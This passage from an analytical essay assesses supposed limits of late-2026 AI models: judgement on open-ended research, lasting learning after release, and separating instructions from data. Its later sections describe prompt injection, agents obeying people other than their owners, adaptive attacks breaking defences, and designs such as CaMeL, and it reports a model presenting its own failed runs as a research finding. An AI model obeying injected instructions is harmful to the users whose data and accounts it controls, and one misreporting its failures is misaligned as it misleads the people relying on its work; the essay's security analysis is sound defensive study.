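A better record would need claims collected before anyone knew whether they were true. The Manifold question is a small start, since it came from a survey of AI forecasts for 2026, with the dates and criteria written down in advance. Someone could do the same for claims of a limit by collecting every one made at a few conferences in a given year and checking them all five years later.

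For now, the reason behind a claim is a better guide than how often such claims fail. The perceptron theorems and Kambhampati's argument about fixed computation per token each relied on a specific obstacle. Both limits stopped applying when somebody removed the obstacle, so a reader could have asked how hard that would be. LeCun's argument also relied on an obstacle, but it assumed that models couldn't recover from mistakes, which a tester could have checked by reading transcripts. Among optimistic predictions, the successes of 2026 came mostly in tasks where a program can check the answer and one success in many attempts is enough. Self-driving cars and replacing radiologists required near-perfect reliability, the ability to handle rare cases, and somebody to take responsibility. A prediction that depends on those deserves a much later date.

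## Applying the tests to weaknesses of late 2026

An assessor who has checked the test, the prompts, the training and the relevant proofs still has to state a conclusion. Using a short form makes the conclusion easy for others to check and hard for the assessor to quietly change later.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the system fails to do, under which conditions and by what standard |
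| Causes excluded | Explanations that somebody has tested and ruled out |
| Causes still open | Explanations that nobody has tested properly |
| Confidence | The probability that the failure is real and, separately, that it is structural |
| Date | When the assessor reached the verdict |
| What would overturn it | A result that somebody could realistically obtain |

A verdict needs separate confidence numbers for the failure and its cause, because an assessor can be almost sure that models fail at something and have little idea why. The causes not yet ruled out often turn out to matter most. In 2023, a careful verdict on the reversal curse would have listed among them the lack of training on the facts in the opposite order. Nobody had tried that training, and it turned out to be the remedy.

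The probabilities in the verdicts below are judgements, not calculations, and a reasonable person could move most of them by ten points or more.

### Judgement without quick feedback

A program can check a proof but not whether a research question is worth a year of somebody's time. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added some tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's staff scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

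The designs have improved, though. A year earlier, METR rated the models' work "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can be above the bar and still be of no use, presumably because METR's bar is lower than what its researchers would want before they used a design themselves.

The strength of "none useful" as evidence depends on how many designs there were and how often people's designs would have been useful. Suppose METR's staff would find one in five of a competent colleague's designs useful. A set of ten such designs would contain no useful ones about 11% of the time, but a set of thirty only about 0.1% of the time. The staff's judgments would also be more reliable if they didn't know which designs came from a model.

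The philosophical arguments may come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, describes LMCA as a benchmark of over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. If the benchmark treats human ratings as the correct scores, a model with better judgement than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them. This problem probably doesn't explain today's results, but it will matter more as models approach the human score.

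METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 provides limited evidence about the model's judgement. METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of what Anthropic told METR and because the model did well on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speedrun is timed, so a good result is little evidence that the model can choose which experiments are worth running. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

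The evidence on the previous version was lopsided in the same way. METR (2026) had Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1 on 212 benchmarks, but ran only a few evaluations itself. In one of them, Sunlight, an agent has to do open-ended research and write a report.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, provides more direct evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. But Anthropic also observed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as it had in earlier models. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

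### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Hong therefore tested essentially the same model that METR had assessed, but on work much harder to check than a speedrun.

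*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round that tested AI systems on tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The tasks fell into five categories and included designing graphics and planning research projects. Each had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

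An average of 65% can be far from acceptable work. If a model met each of a rubric's 20 items independently 65% of the time, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To meet all 20 half the time, it would need to meet each item 96.6% of the time. Real items aren't independent, but steady gains could still stay hidden for years and then appear as a sudden jump, as with the ten-digit answers scored all or nothing.

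Some of the failures were mistakes that a good researcher would have caught. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Utsho and colleagues did something similar in published research when they counted running out of tokens as a collapse on their puzzles. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a crowded, hard-to-read graph, while a human designer produced a simple one.

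Epoch AI also removed the task of making a basic chart because models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a company that wants to know what to automate next, but it distorts the headline result. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, so a fixed set of tasks would show progress better.

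### What more feedback could do

Reinforcement learning needs a usable signal of success, and judgement tasks often lack one. The signal can be unclear, because only an expert can recognise good work, or slow, because nobody knows for years whether a decision was right.

A company can buy clearer feedback. Sun and colleagues' experiment, which taught a model an unfamiliar programming language, took about 346,000 attempts. If an expert spent half an hour grading each attempt, the grading would take 173,000 hours, or a year's work for about 87 people. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $17 million, which the largest AI companies can easily afford. Experts would disagree about some of the grades, and a model might learn to impress them instead of doing good work, but neither problem makes training impossible.

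Spending more money helps much less when feedback is slow. If a research programme takes three years to succeed or fail, the first reward arrives three years after the first attempt, however many experts the company hires. Slow feedback is the strongest candidate for a structural limit, though the limit would lie in the training method rather than the transformer. A different method might let a model learn more from a few results, as people have to.

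Todd argues that slow and unclear feedback will only delay progress. On this view, the usual training methods still work on tasks with such feedback but take longer, and models carry over some of what they learn from tasks with checkable answers. Todd thinks AI is a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly. METR's ratings are consistent with this. AI companies presumably didn't train their models on METR's opinions of these designs, so the improvement probably carried over from other training.

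Naam is more doubtful, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in well-known forecasts. This is a disagreement about evidence. People who trust METR's ratings will expect the gap to close soon, while those who give more weight to the internal data will point out that, as Faisal reports, METR has only a few judgement tasks, so progress on them is hard to predict. Both groups could agree on a test in advance, such as giving the same tasks to the models of late 2027 and to experienced people for comparison.

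| Entry | Verdict on judgement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the best models of late 2026 do not meet the standard of professional staff on open-ended research and design tasks |
| Causes excluded | An automatic grader that rejected good designs in METR's test, since people scored them; general weakness, since the same models do very well in mathematics and programming |
| Causes still open | Missing context that employees have; no chance to revise the work after comments; too little expert feedback in training; feedback too slow for current training methods |
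| Confidence | 90% that the failure is real, 15% that it is structural |
| Date | December 2026 |
| What would overturn it | The failure: staff who don't know who did the work accept a model's as often as a colleague's. The view that it is fixable: scores on a fixed set of tasks stay flat for two more generations despite extensive training on expert feedback |

The 15% is for open-ended work as a whole. For decisions whose results take years, it should be higher, perhaps 30%.

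### Why released models do not learn

An employee who makes a mistake will usually avoid it a month later, but a language model may repeat the same mistake indefinitely because most companies do not change a model's weights while people are using it.

One reason is that a company serves millions of people from copies of the same weights. To let the model learn separately from each person, the company would have to store a separate version for each, which would take a terabyte per person for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Companies can avoid most of this storage with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model.

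Developers could instead add everyone's corrections to the shared weights, but then one person's private information might appear in another person's chat, and malicious users could corrupt the model for everyone. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to post abuse. Changing the weights also makes earlier safety tests less informative. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, and a model that changed every night would be different long before a test of that length was finished.

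Some products do change this often. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions and released new versions several times a day. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Frequent updates are therefore practical when feedback is immediate and most users want much the same thing. Teaching a model one person's job this way is harder because the feedback is scarcer and may not apply to anyone else.

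### What notes and long contexts can replace

A model can learn within a conversation because the whole conversation is part of its input. Some models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words a day at work would fill that in under eight weeks. A model may also overlook details in such a long input.

Notes last longer. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues describe have a long-term memory file, daily logs and a search tool. Before the software condenses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agents can also edit their own operating instructions, which the software includes in the input on every turn. So an agent can behave differently next week because of something it learned today, without any change to its weights.

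Notes work well for anything the model can put into words and will know to look for, such as a client's address or the command that restarts a server. They work less well for skills. A person can't learn the violin by reading good notes, and a model may have similar trouble when a skill consists of many small choices. Notes also lose information, which helps explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on them.

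A tester could measure how far notes replace learning by letting an agent practise a kind of task 200 times, with feedback, and write whatever notes it likes. The tester could then compare it on new tasks with a second copy, trained on the same 200 attempts but without the notes. If the copy with notes does as well, the fact that its weights are fixed hardly matters for that kind of task. If the trained copy does much better, it has learned something from the attempts that the notes did not capture.

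### Why new learning can erase old

Training a network on something new can damage what it learned earlier, because it uses the same weights for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two, and it quickly stopped getting the first set right.

Learning a new answer can make an old one wrong, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. We then train the model to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the answer, and training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The new answer is now right, but the inputs (1, 1) give 4 instead of 2.

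Weights of 3 and −1 would give both right answers, and training on both examples together would find them. So the model has room for both facts, and training on the new one alone erased the old one. Developers can prevent much forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay. Replay makes every update more expensive, and someone who downloads an open model usually doesn't have its original training data.

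In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Training then minimises

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where the new loss measures error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, this fails. The penalty stops w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3 and gives w₂ no reason to move, so both answers are wrong. Large networks have many weights that matter little for any particular task, which gives the method more room to work.

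### Recent progress on lasting learning

Lin and colleagues (2025) at Meta reduced forgetting by changing fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, they used a model with a large bank of memory slots. Each token uses only a few slots, and they updated only those most specific to the new facts. The model's score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on new facts, by 71% with an adapter, and by 11% with their method, although the model learned the new facts equally well.

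*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model to do without an example what it can already do with one. The model first attempts a task without the example. Training then moves its prediction for each token towards what the same model would have predicted with the example. Because the target comes from the model itself, its behaviour has to change less than if it imitated answers from another source. In the experiments, a model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

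In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) updated a model's weights while it worked on a single hard problem, and got record results in mathematics and programming. They wanted one excellent solution, so the model didn't need to keep its other abilities. A transformer can therefore learn on the job, at least for one problem at a time.

These results make a structural limit less likely. So does Wang and colleagues' finding that the same training made Llama and Gemma models forget some operations while Qwen models mostly kept them. But a handful of skills is far fewer than an employee learns in a year, and small losses could add up over thousands of updates.

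Learning at work also requires judgement about what to learn. If GPT-6 Astra had updated its weights after the pilot experiment at Epoch AI, it might have permanently learned a false conclusion about the models it tested. People have this problem too, but a company that combined lessons from millions of conversations could spread one mistake to every user.

| Entry | Verdict on lasting learning |
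|---|---|
| Claim | Most released models do not gain lasting skills from their work unless a developer trains them again, although notes can preserve facts and instructions |
| Causes excluded | A transformer that cannot change after release, since researchers and companies have updated such models; a lack of room for old and new skills together, at least for a few skills |
| Causes still open | Forgetting over thousands of updates; the cost of separate versions; the need to repeat safety tests; poor choices about what to learn |
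| Confidence | 95% that the failure is real, 20% that it is structural |
| Date | December 2026 |
| What would overturn it | The failure: after six months of ordinary work, typical released models do better at the job without their notes and no worse on old tests. The view that it is fixable: every method tried forgets more and more as updates accumulate |

Assessors could agree on all this evidence and still give different verdicts. If one holds the released weights fixed, the model cannot store anything new in them, and no experiment could show otherwise. If another allows the developer to keep training, the failure is mostly a matter of cost and method. If a third counts the notes as part of the system, the system already learns some things. They can settle the disagreement without more evidence by saying which system they mean.

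### Telling instructions from data

When an assistant summarises an email, the email is data, so the assistant should report any instructions in it, not follow them. Shapira and colleagues consider failures of this kind fundamental, because the model receives the user's request and the email as the same kind of token.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and some complied with people who weren't their owners. Agents also resisted some attacks, including one that used social engineering (manipulating somebody through conversation). So the models could sometimes tell who had authority, but not reliably. This is a serious security failure because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

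The transformer architecture doesn't require instructions and data to be represented the same way at the input. Chat models already receive markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, but the words after a marker start out the same whoever wrote them. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) changed this by rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token, so the word "delete" starts out differently in an email than in an instruction. After ordinary training on following instructions, the ASIDE models separated instructions from data much better than standard models did, without extra weights.

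A marker doesn't ensure that the model follows it, so training still matters. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize instructions from the developer and user over those in web pages or tool results. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including some kinds that were not in its training.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences because they had tested them against fixed sets of attacks. Such a test estimates how often a defence fails on those attacks, but what matters is the worst case that a determined person can find.

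Even a success rate of 0.1% may be too high, because an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once. A long run of failed attempts would also be little evidence about attackers better than those in the test.

### Designs that do not rely on the model

Another approach is to build the system so that the model's mistakes can't do much harm. The simplest version is to give an agent only the permissions it needs and have a person confirm anything serious, such as a payment.

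Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads outside text but has no tools and can only fill in values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any action that breaks the user's rules. Text in an email can therefore supply a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program.

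CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text, while an undefended system completed 84%. If its software and rules are correct, its guarantee holds whether or not the model detects an attack. But the rules take work to write, and people who have to approve too many actions may stop reading what they approve.

Some tasks do not fit this design. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the email becomes a source of instructions. The assistant must then decide whether the manager really sent it and would want what it asks for. People get this wrong too, which is why fraudulent invoices work. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". This limit may apply to any system that has to act on messages from strangers, whatever its architecture.

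| Entry | Verdict on separating instructions from data |
|---|---|
| Claim | A model that receives its user's instructions and outside text in one stream cannot dependably ignore instructions in that text when attackers adapt to its defences |
| Causes excluded | A faulty test, since the failure has occurred in live systems; a complete lack of relevant training, since models with such training still fail |
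| Causes still open | Too little training against adaptive attackers; words that look the same whoever wrote them; tasks in which outside text should change what the agent does |
| Confidence | 95% that the failure is real, 65% that it is structural for the model alone |
| Date | December 2026 |
| What would overturn it | Well-paid attackers with full knowledge of the defences fail for a year against a model with no outside protection, and it still does its ordinary work |

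Assessors could disagree here about both what to hold fixed and the evidence. One who looks only at the model may agree with Shapira and colleagues, while another who looks at a product built like CaMeL may consider the problem largely solved for tasks with a fixed plan. Those verdicts are compatible because they are about different things. Two assessors who both look only at the model could still disagree about how much training and better marking will help. One may expect the success rate of attacks to keep falling until it hardly matters, while the other expects attackers to improve just as fast. Only repeated tests against attackers who adapt to each new model can settle that disagreement.
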